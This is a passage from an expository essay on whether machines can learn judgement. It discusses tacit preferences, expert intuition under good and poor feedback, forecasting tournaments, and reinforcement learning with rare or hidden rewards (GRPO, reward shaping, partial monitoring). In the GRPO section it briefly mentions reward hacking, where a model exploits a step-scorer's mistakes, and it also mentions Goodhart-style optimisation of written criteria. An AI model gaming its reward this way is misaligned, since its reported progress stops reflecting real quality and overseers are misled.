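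Smith's further claim, that a system with judgement must have something at stake and care about the truth, is harder to accept. Testers can check whether a program questions its inputs, for example by giving it a budget in the wrong currency. If it noticed such errors and reliably chose the better applications, it would be choosing well whether or not it cared. Smith might have answered that a system that doesn't care would eventually fail in some unfamiliar situation. That is possible, but it is a prediction about behaviour, and he supported it with examples rather than measurements.

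### Learning what nobody can state

The usual reply to Polanyi and Dreyfus is that a machine can learn a skill without anyone stating the rules. Developers can train a neural network on many photographs labelled with people's names until it labels new ones correctly, even though neither the developers nor the people who labelled the photographs can say how they recognise faces. This works as long as there are plenty of correctly labelled examples.

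In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can learn from people's choices beyond what programs and written criteria can capture. They assembled 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, divided into 42 tasks in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. People had already made these judgements for their own reasons, such as when a conference accepted a paper, an editor chose articles for a homepage, or readers voted for a story. About 16 million of the judgements were individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest came from totals such as likes and upvotes.

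For each task, the researchers used three methods to predict which texts people had preferred. They started with programs that check something definite, such as whether a code change breaks any test that used to pass. They then added written criteria, such as whether a mathematical argument is brief and clear, and had a language model score each text against them. Finally, they trained a language model on the texts and people's judgements. This "full model" could learn patterns that nobody had described, and one version was also given the scores on the criteria. The researchers reported whichever version did better.

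They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that was not preferred. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They then calculated how much of the full model's advantage over a coin toss the written criteria could match:

$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

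For example, one task was to predict which short stories got more upvotes on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum. The criteria had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model had an AUC of 0.792. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the articulable share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57%. The researchers call the other 43% the *articulability gap*.

The table gives one task from each field. The figures for criteria include the programs as well.

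| Task | Programs | Criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Code changes accepted by a project | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Votes for mathematical answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
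| Public comments that got an official response | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |

On average, the criteria recovered at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and academic peer review. These comparisons cover only the 28 tasks for which there was a usable full model.

The results for mathematics and coding matter because developers usually treat these fields as verifiable. When Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which answer a person would accept on a mathematics forum, programs that checked correctness had an AUC of at most 0.55. Several answers to a question may be correct, and people may then prefer the one that is easier to follow, which a correctness check doesn't measure.

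### The surprise about humour

Written criteria recovered about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the best criteria were how shareable a joke was and whether it misled the reader before a reveal. Across the humour tasks, programs recovered only 34% of what the criteria could, the lowest figure of the seven fields.

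This doesn't mean that someone could learn to judge jokes just by reading the criteria. The language model that scored each joke for shareability was trained on an enormous amount of internet text, so it may have used knowledge of what people share that nobody has written down as a rule. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as articulable depends on who is applying the criteria. For example, someone from the eighteenth century could read the word "shareable" and not know which jokes would do well on Reddit.

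They also mention a study in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. The code, like the criteria for jokes, relied on knowledge it did not contain. The share of their judgement that people can put into words therefore probably overstates how much of it the words alone capture.

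### Missing criteria

The gap could also be overstated if the researchers failed to find the best criteria. They took some from existing guidance and had language models propose others after seeing examples. For short stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated the AUC would level off at 0.668.

To estimate what they had missed, they adapted *capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly all the fish in today's catch already have tags from earlier catches, there are probably few untagged fish left in the lake. Similarly, if a new round of searching mostly produces criteria that earlier rounds had already found, there are probably few left to find. Let $G$ be the improvement in AUC from the latest round and $\mu$ the share of its proposals that were new. The estimated value of the missing criteria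 is

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if the latest round added 0.008 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would add about 0.008 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.002.

The estimate assumes the search finds the most valuable criteria first, so it could miss an unusual one that was worth a lot. For citations and four other tasks, the estimate still left room for an improvement of more than 0.05. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. An experienced fiction editor, for example, might have thought of criteria that the language models didn't.

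### Taste and spurious cues

The full model may have another advantage, unrelated to taste, because it can learn *spurious cues*, which predict people's choices without making a text any better. On the mathematics forum, one cue was whether an answer was posted first. For conference papers, the cues included unidiomatic English and a link to a public code repository in the abstract.

The researchers listed 70 possible cues for short stories and removed the part of the full model's score that these cues could predict. As they accounted for more cues, the full model's AUC fell from 0.79 towards about 0.73. Using 0.73, the articulable share becomes 0.165/0.23, or about 72%, and the gap falls from 43% to 28%. A small change in AUC changes these percentages a lot because the calculation only counts the part above 0.5.

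Neither percentage is clearly right. A longer story may be better partly because it is longer, so removing the cues can also remove real quality. The criteria may benefit from some of the same cues, and if removing them also lowered the criteria's score, the share would be lower than 72%. Spurious cues probably don't fully explain the gap for stories, though, because adding the full model to the combined criteria and cues still raised the AUC by about 0.10.

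The evidence is weaker for most other tasks. When Spangher and colleagues removed spurious cues from the full model's score in thirteen tasks, the model still outperformed the criteria in only three. They consider the other ten results uninformative because the method is deliberately harsh on the full model. That is fair, but it means the test doesn't support the gap in those ten tasks. For papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, the spurious cues alone predicted acceptance better than the criteria did, with an AUC of 0.690 compared with 0.668.

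### The number of judges

The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Criteria recovered the most when experts picked a few winners and the least when a community voted. In academia, they recovered 64% for papers picked for special presentation, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. In creative writing, there was no gap for expert lists of the best stories.

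Spangher and colleagues regard this as consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, because larger groups may share norms that nobody has written down. The evidence is suggestive, but the tasks differ in many other ways. Upvotes and citations, for example, depend on who sees a text as well as on what readers think of it. The result for the expert lists is also weaker evidence because neither method predicted those lists well. The criteria had an AUC of about 0.61, so the full model had little predictable preference to add to.

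### What stated criteria leave out

The gap affects which texts a system would choose. Spangher and colleagues looked at sixteen tasks in which people had chosen between several texts, such as answers to the same question. In thirteen of these, the text the full model ranked highest matched the human choice more often than the text the criteria ranked highest. When their top choices differed, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria about which paper would be highly cited, and 1.5 times as often for short stories.

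The researchers also tested selecting machine-written texts by stated criteria. They had three language models write 18 responses to each prompt and, for stories, added some written by people. The text the full model ranked highest was, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the ranking by criteria, while the text ranked highest by criteria was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Selecting by criteria alone therefore lost more on the full model's ranking than selecting by the full model lost on the criteria.

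For one prompt, about a necromancer, the piece ranked highest by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was about half dialogue, while the full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each method ranked the other's top choice about tenth out of 22. In general, the criteria rewarded escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext and voice.

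The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. If developers use written criteria as a reward, a model may improve on every criterion while losing qualities that nobody managed to list. This is plausible, but the experiment is only limited evidence for it, because the researchers did not ask people which of the generated texts they preferred or train a model on either ranking. Some of the asymmetry probably comes from how they built the full model, since it could learn to give weight to whatever the criteria measured, but the criteria could not include what only the full model had learned.

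### Popularity and quality

Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. The gap is the difference between what one trained model learned and what one collection of criteria captured. They ruled out several other explanations, but they did not show that the model learned what an editor knows, or distinguish bodily knowledge from knowledge that comes from a group. They also note that citations measure attention, and that a decision to accept a code change reflects the maintainers' priorities as well as the code's quality.

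Their results support the view that a network can learn some preferences that people have not managed to state, at least for short stories and citations. But a tacit preference can be mistaken even when it is widely shared. Suppose a foundation trained a model on thirty years of its officers' decisions. The model might learn to recognise the applications they liked, partly from signs that none of them could describe. If the officers had always been too suspicious of small new groups, the model would probably learn that as well, and this would make its predictions of their decisions more accurate.

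## When does experience teach people good judgement?

The usual argument that a machine could learn judgement without feedback is that people seem to do so. Some grants officers, diplomats and magistrates have a reputation for deciding well, even though they rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided otherwise. But a reputation doesn't measure how good someone's decisions are. When psychologists compared experienced people's judgements with what happened, the results depended heavily on the kind of feedback those people had learned from.

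### The doctor who was always right

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story by the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. The physician was known for identifying typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, and they were always correct. But he did not wash his hands between patients, and according to Thomas he was spreading typhoid himself, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients he examined.

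Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of the first 100 patients the physician picked out already had typhoid and that he infected the other 90. He would have seen 100 correct predictions. A colleague who picked out the same patients without touching them would have been wrong 90 times. After 1,000 patients, the physician would have had ten times as much evidence for his method, but the method would have been no better. To discover his mistake, he needed to leave some patients' tongues untouched or wash his hands, but his perfect record gave him no reason to try either.

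The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this case in 2001 to introduce *wicked* learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it connects each outcome to the right action or judgement. A tennis player who sees where every serve lands is learning in a kind environment. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), Hogarth adds that taking one action can prevent people from learning what another would have done, and that some feedback only makes them more confident in a false belief.

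### Where people learn and where they decide

Hogarth's later version of the idea compares the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which she uses what she learned. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who uses a test to choose job candidates.

| How the settings compare | The manager's situation | Type |
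|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Some cases are missing from what she learned | She never sees how low scorers would have done, because she didn't hire them | Wicked |
| Some cases she learned from no longer occur | The best candidates have stopped applying, and she hasn't noticed | Wicked |
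| The settings only partly overlap | The people she hires get excellent mentors, which improves their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | She judges by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with the job | Wicked |

The physician is like the manager whose recruits get mentors, because his own treatment of the patients helped produce the results. The grants officer is like the manager who never sees how low scorers would have done.

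A kind environment can still be hard to predict. If the test is very noisy, the manager may do worse than she would in some wicked environments. But noise tends to average out as she sees more candidates, whereas more experience may not correct a systematic mismatch.

Missing cases can also make some mistakes last longer than others. Suppose that small research groups succeed 40% of the time, and that every new officer funds two of them and gives up on small groups if both fail. The chance of two failures is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so over a third of officers will stop and never see the results that would have corrected them. An officer whose first two grants both succeed may think too highly of small groups, but she will keep funding them, and later results can correct her. Researchers call this the *hot-stove effect*. It could leave a foundation's most experienced officers too pessimistic on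 average, even if each reasoned sensibly from her own results.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

For much of their careers, Daniel Kahneman showed that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuitions, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree when they began to work together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agree on two conditions that must hold before anyone can develop skilled intuition.

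One condition is that the environment is regular enough to contain *valid cues*, signs that reliably go with what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Public information is unlikely to predict how well a particular share will do, because the price would already have changed to reflect it. Valid cues can still leave the outcome uncertain. Poker meets this condition because good bets pay off more often than bad ones, even though a good player still loses many hands.

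The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which requires long practice with fast, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein think of intuition as recognition. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired, and she can only recognise patterns she has had the chance to learn.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether their experienced members performed well. The good performers included chess masters, test pilots, astronomers, livestock judges, accountants and insurance analysts. The poor performers included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at only some of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein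 think this mix of skill within a profession is normal. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking what customers owe and much worse at spotting fraud. A grants officer's work seems most similar to that of admissions officers and personnel selectors, who also choose among applicants and see only what becomes of the ones they accept.

People can't tell by introspection which kind of intuition they have. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and felt that he had come to know each of them and could foresee how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*. His experience also suggests that feedback is not always enough. The results he received were statistics about a group, and they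 did not weaken his impression of the person in front of him.

### Clinicians and formulas

Kahneman got the idea of the illusion partly from a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which he read in 1955. The book reviewed about twenty studies that compared how accurately people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted such things as whether students would do well or offenders would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

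Later research covers many more studies and is less one-sided. According to Kahneman and Klein, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 comparisons, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. So the clinicians did at least as well as the formulas in just over half of the comparisons.

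Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, because people give different answers to the same case on different days. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he built a formula that predicted the clinician's judgements from the eleven test scales, then tested both the formula and the clinician on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

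Suppose an officer's way of weighing applications, applied consistently, would produce scores that have a correlation of 0.4 with how projects turn out. If half of the variance in her actual scores comes from mood, tiredness and other random influences, the correlation falls to 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. A formula that copied her weighting without the random part would bring it back to 0.4.

Goldberg's result is encouraging for a model trained on a foundation's past decisions, because it means that a model of people's judgements can be more accurate than the people themselves, even without data on outcomes. But consistency removes only random error, so the model would keep any bias that the foundation's officers shared.

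Correcting such a bias requires results. Kahneman and Klein say that building a formula to replace human judgement requires, among other things, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Lenders have all three, and formulas have largely taken over approving personal loans. The grants officer's foundation has very little of any of them.

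### Political experts

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of judgement in a field with poor feedback. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as economic growth, the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. Gardner and Tetlock report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than all the experts.

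People forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than specialists, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017). Style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and often said "however" "foxes". The foxes did better, partly because they changed their minds more. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that when an event surprised them, foxes moved about 59% as far as probability theory required, given what they had said beforehand, and hedgehogs moved 19% as far. If the theory called for raising a probability from 30% to 50%, a typical fox would have gone to about 42% and a typical hedgehog to about 34%.

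These experts did eventually see what happened, but they had ways to avoid learning from it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two common defences: the predicted event almost happened, or it will still happen one day. Vague language makes it easier to avoid admitting a mistake. Someone who says a war "might" break out could mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, so neither war nor peace would prove her wrong.

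Tetlock's study has two limitations. He had to promise the experts anonymity, so they had little to gain from being accurate. He also left out questions the experts would have found too easy (Econlib, 2005), so his results concern disputed questions and don't show that experts are wrong about the core findings of their fields.

Kahneman and Klein go beyond the results when they take the experts' failure as a sign that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They argue that history depends on accidents such as the sex of the embryo that became Hitler. Events decades away may indeed be impossible to forecast. But if we treat failure as proof that an environment has no valid cues, we could never discover that experts had missed some. The success of the statistical models suggests that at least some of Tetlock's questions had regularities to find.

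### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament that gave forecasters much of what Tetlock's experts had lacked. Five research teams gave daily probabilities for events such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The agency measured their accuracy with the *Brier score*, which for a forecast probability $p$ is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

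The score discourages exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100% instead, she expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30.

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run. Its best method of combining forecasts was 60% more accurate than the simple average of forecasters who worked alone without training. The project randomly assigned people to different conditions, so it could estimate what caused the improvement. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training improved accuracy by about 10%, and that working in teams or prediction markets improved it by about another 10%. Better statistical methods of combining forecasts added 35% over simple averaging.

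In the tournament, grouping many decisions by the same person separated judgement from luck far better than Frank Knight had expected. Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they didn't. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the elite forecasters' continued success may have come from working with other good forecasters or from living up to the title of "superforecaster".

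Forecasters' confidence also came to match their accuracy more closely. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years, and found that forecasters were overconfident by only 3 percentage points, or 1 point if they had training and worked in a team. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and guard against both overconfidence and excessive caution.

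This is strong evidence for training and teamwork, but weaker evidence for scoring itself, because the project varied only those two conditions and scored everyone. Tetlock's earlier experts had no scores and did much worse, but they were also different people answering different questions. Weather forecasters, who get clear results within a day or so, provide some further support. Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best calibrated of all professions, meaning that rain falls on about 70% of the days when they give it a 70% chance. But their forecasts for more than a week ahead are little better than a coin toss.

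### Learning from other people's results

People are born with some useful tendencies, and they learn from teachers, by copying each other and by imagining what might happen, as well as from the results of their own decisions. The hour of training, for example, improved forecasts before the forecasters had seen how any of their questions turned out.

In a more detailed case, some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and found a range of signs, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. After confirming these with nurses at another hospital, the researchers created a course for new staff, so that beginners could learn what to look for without missing an infection first.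 But the knowledge in the course still came from outcomes, since the experienced nurses had learned it by watching many babies become ill or stay well.

Imitation has the same limitation. A student who copied the typhoid doctor would also have spread the disease by feeling patients' tongues, so his predictions of typhoid would soon have proved accurate too.

Imagination can go further, because it covers cases that nobody has seen. Klein's fire commanders usually thought of a single plan, pictured how it would unfold, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman and Klein think that firefighters have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought. But imagined fires behave as the commander expects, and his expectations come mostly from real fires. Those expectations could easily mislead him in a skyscraper where the heat shielding has been damaged in an unexpected way. Simulations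 written by someone else similarly depend on what whoever wrote them knows. Hogarth and colleagues report that after watching a simulation produce one outcome after another, people gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that most people get wrong. That worked because the researchers already knew the right probabilities and could build them into the simulation.

Hogarth thinks some intuitive responses are more or less innate but many, if not most, are learned. Evolution shaped the innate ones through outcomes too, since animals that failed to jump at a sudden noise were less likely to leave descendants. It could have given the officer a sense of when a person is lying to her, but it can't have prepared her to judge the odds of curing a crop disease.

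### What to expect of a machine

None of these studies shows people acquiring sound judgement in a field where nobody ever saw the results. There is therefore little reason to think that experienced officers can reliably tell which searches for a cure will succeed, and it would be unfair to reject a machine because it can't. A fairer test would give the machine, the officers and a simple formula the same applications, and compare their predictions on the ones whose results are eventually known. The formula is needed because matching experts can be a very low standard. In Tetlock's study, a program could have matched the average expert and still lost to a rule that predicted no change.

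For decisions whose results are never known, Kahneman and Klein's advice about human experts seems to apply equally well to machines. They recommend ignoring how confident the expert sounds and asking whether the field has regularities and whether the expert had a real chance to learn them. A foundation could ask a model's developers the same questions. It could ask what outcomes, if any, the model or its teachers learned from, and how closely those cases resemble the applications the model will judge.

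Even good answers would cover only part of the officer's work, because a perfect forecasting record would not show that she had judged well how much each possible result mattered.

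## What can be learned when reward is rare, late or never seen?

Machines that learn by reinforcement need outcomes too, because training has to distinguish better actions from worse ones. More attempts or a better search may find a reward that is only rare, but more attempts may add nothing if nobody ever sees the outcome. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely when more attempts add nothing.

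### Comparing attempts at the same task

Developers often train language models on verifiable rewards with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. The model attempts the same question several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the *advantage* of attempt $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

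where $r_i$ is its reward, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group and std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the success has an advantage of about 3.87 and each failure has one of about −0.26.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 16 succeed. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as

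$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 81.5% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts therefore learns nothing from about 98.4% of its groups. It would need 693 attempts per group to have an even chance of at least one success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons about this kind of training, warns that the range of useful questions shrinks as the model improves, because it now always solves the easy ones and still never solves the hard ones.

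*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. This is weak evidence that these failures hold a model back, since a worse model would fail more problems anyway. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a more specific danger in GRPO, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. When the advantages are all zero, only that penalty affects training, and it can undo what the model had learned about hard problems.

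Several methods make better use of the successes that do occur. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes some that replace groups of attempts that all earn the same reward, give more weight to neglected tasks, or derive a signal from the model's uncertainty. Replacing groups saves computing power, but it can't help with a problem the model never solves.

Xia and colleagues tried giving hints. When every attempt at a question fails, a second model reads one of the failures and a correct solution, then writes a hint. The first model tries again with the hint, which will not be available after training. "Try factoring the left-hand side" is a better hint than the factorisation itself, because the model might have thought of factoring on its own. Xia and colleagues prove that

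$$p \geq p_h\, e^{-\rho},$$

where $p$ is the success rate without the hint, $p_h$ is the rate with it, and $\rho$ measures how much the correct attempts rely on the hint. Suppose that half of the hinted attempts succeed. If each correct attempt is ten times as likely with the hint as without it, the model must already succeed at least 5% of the time without it. If each is 1,000 times as likely, the guarantee falls to 0.05%.

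The second model was trained to write hints that led to a mix of correct and incorrect answers, with little reliance on the hints themselves. The method beat both ordinary GRPO and earlier kinds of hint in the paper's tests. However, the hint-writer needs a correct solution, which is available for a set of mathematics problems, but which nobody could supply for the grants officer's choice between a better test and a possible cure.

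### Which step earned the reward?

Even when an attempt succeeds, it may be unclear which actions deserve the credit. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every piece of text in an attempt the same advantage. If a proof has forty steps and only the last is wrong, training discourages all forty. Good steps should appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so these errors tend to average out, but this takes longer when sequences are long.

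If a final score is the sum of 100 independent choices that matter equally, each choice has a correlation of only 0.1 with the score. Detecting the effect of one choice with reasonable confidence would take roughly 400 attempts. With 10,000 choices, the correlation falls to 0.01 and the number of attempts rises to about 40,000.

A *value function* can reduce this difficulty by estimating the return that the system can expect from each situation. A common version, called Q-learning, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it updates the estimate:

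$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ sets how far each result moves the estimate. Suppose a robot has to take three steps along a corridor to earn a reward of 1, all its estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 1. After the first trip, its estimate for the last step is 1 and the other two are still zero. The second trip raises the estimate for the middle step to 0.9, and the third raises the estimate for the first step to 0.81, which gives the robot a reason to take that step even though it earns no immediate reward.

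*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) lists the conditions under which Q-learning will find the best policy: there are finitely many states and actions, the rules don't change, and the system keeps trying every action in every state. The system also has to see the rewards. For example, a foundation could learn to value a promising first-year report, but only after following enough projects to the end to find out how often such reports are followed by good results.

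GRPO omits the value function largely to save computing power, since the network that estimates values is typically as large as the language model. An alternative is to train a model to score each reasoning step. This gives more detailed feedback, but *VeriGate* warns that a system trained directly on such scores can exploit the scorer's mistakes, a form of reward hacking.

### Rewards for progress and novelty

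A designer can also add rewards for progress. The simplest version pays a robot 1 for every step towards its goal, but the robot could then step back and forth for ever, collecting 1 each time it moved forward. *Potential-based reward shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $h(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$\gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the goal is four steps away, $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential is minus the number of steps remaining. A step forward earns 1 and a step back costs 1, so every route to the goal earns exactly 4 in extra reward, however much the robot wanders.

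More generally, if the potential is zero at the end, the discounted extras always add up to $-h(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so they can't change which policy is best. They do let the robot learn earlier whether it is making progress. But the designer has to know what progress looks like, and a misleading potential can slow learning. *RLVP* (2026) adds that a potential creates differences within a GRPO group only where the model can make partial progress. If 16 attempts at a proof all go wrong on the first line, they still get the same score.

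Potential-based shaping cannot replace a missing outcome. If the true reward never arrives, the system receives only the shaping rewards, which add up to the same total for every policy. A foundation could use published papers as a potential without changing its goal, but it would still need to see some of the results it cares about.

*Exploration bonuses* encourage a system to try unfamiliar actions. A common bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the system has tried the action in that state and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\beta$ is 1, the bonus is 0.5 after four tries and 0.1 after a hundred. Other methods reward surprise. Parisi and colleagues note that the system stops exploring too soon if such rewards shrink too quickly, and explores for too long if they are too large. These rewards can also be sensitive to noise, so a robot rewarded for surprise might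 spend its time watching static on a broken television.

Many bonuses rely on *optimism*, which means treating an uncertain action as good until experience shows otherwise. This works well when trying an action reveals its reward, but if the reward stays hidden, the system may never correct an estimate that is too high.

### Losses that nobody sees

*Partial monitoring* is a mathematical framework that treats an action's loss separately from what the learner observes. In each of $n$ rounds, an opponent chooses an outcome, and then the learner chooses an action. A *loss matrix* specifies how bad each combination of action and outcome is for the learner, and a *signal matrix* specifies what the learner observes. The learner knows both matrices but observes only the signal.

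The spam filter example comes from *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018). For each email, the filter can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know". A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and "don't know" has a fixed loss $c$. In the table, the loss columns form the loss matrix and the signal columns form the signal matrix.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
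|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | A | A |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | A | A |
| "Don't know" | $c$ | $c$ | A | B |

The regret over $n$ rounds is

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} L(a_t, x_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} L(a, x_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action in round $t$, $x_t$ is the outcome and $L$ is the loss. The filter is learning if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average loss then approaches that of the best fixed answer.

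If "don't know" is removed, the filter gets signal A after every email, so it behaves the same way whether all the emails are spam or none are. Let $q$ be the average share of the $n$ rounds in which it answers "spam". Its expected loss is $(1-q)n$ if every email is spam and $qn$ if none are. These losses add up to $n$, so at least one is $n/2$ or more. The best fixed answer has zero loss in either case, so the filter's regret is at least $n/2$ in one of them.

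This argument holds however the filter works. A larger neural network, more computing power or a million more emails would not help, because none of them would make the signals differ.

### Paying to see the answer

If the filter can answer "don't know", it can find out whether an email was spam, and the difficulty depends on the penalty $c$ for that answer. If $c = 0$, the filter can answer "don't know" every time and have no regret. If $0 < c \le ½$, its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $c > ½$, its regret grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$.

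The problem is easier when answering "don't know" carries a smaller penalty, such as ¼. In *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) consider a filter that is unsure and divides its answers between "spam" and "not spam". One of those answers is wrong for any email, so an even split loses ½ on average. "Don't know" loses only ¼ and also reveals the correct answer, so the filter has a good reason to ask when it most needs information.

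When $c$ is more than ½, guessing always adds less loss on average than asking, so the filter has to accept extra loss to learn. If it asks about $k$ emails, its estimate of the share of spam will be off by roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. Its total regret over $n$ emails is then roughly $ck$ from asking plus $n/\sqrt{k}$ from mistakes. If the filter asks about 100 of a million emails, mistakes add about 100,000 to the regret. If it asks about 10,000, they add about 10,000, which is close to what asking adds. The best $k$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, and so does the regret.

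These cases illustrate three of the four classes of partial-monitoring game, and the filter that can't request feedback belongs to the fourth. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) classified almost all games with two possible outcomes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for all finite games in 2018.

| Class | Growth of regret | Regret after 100 times as many rounds |
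|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | Still 0 |
| Easy | About $\sqrt{n}$ | About 10 times as much |
| Hard | About $n^{2/3}$ | About 22 times as much |
| Hopeless | Proportional to $n$ | About 100 times as much |

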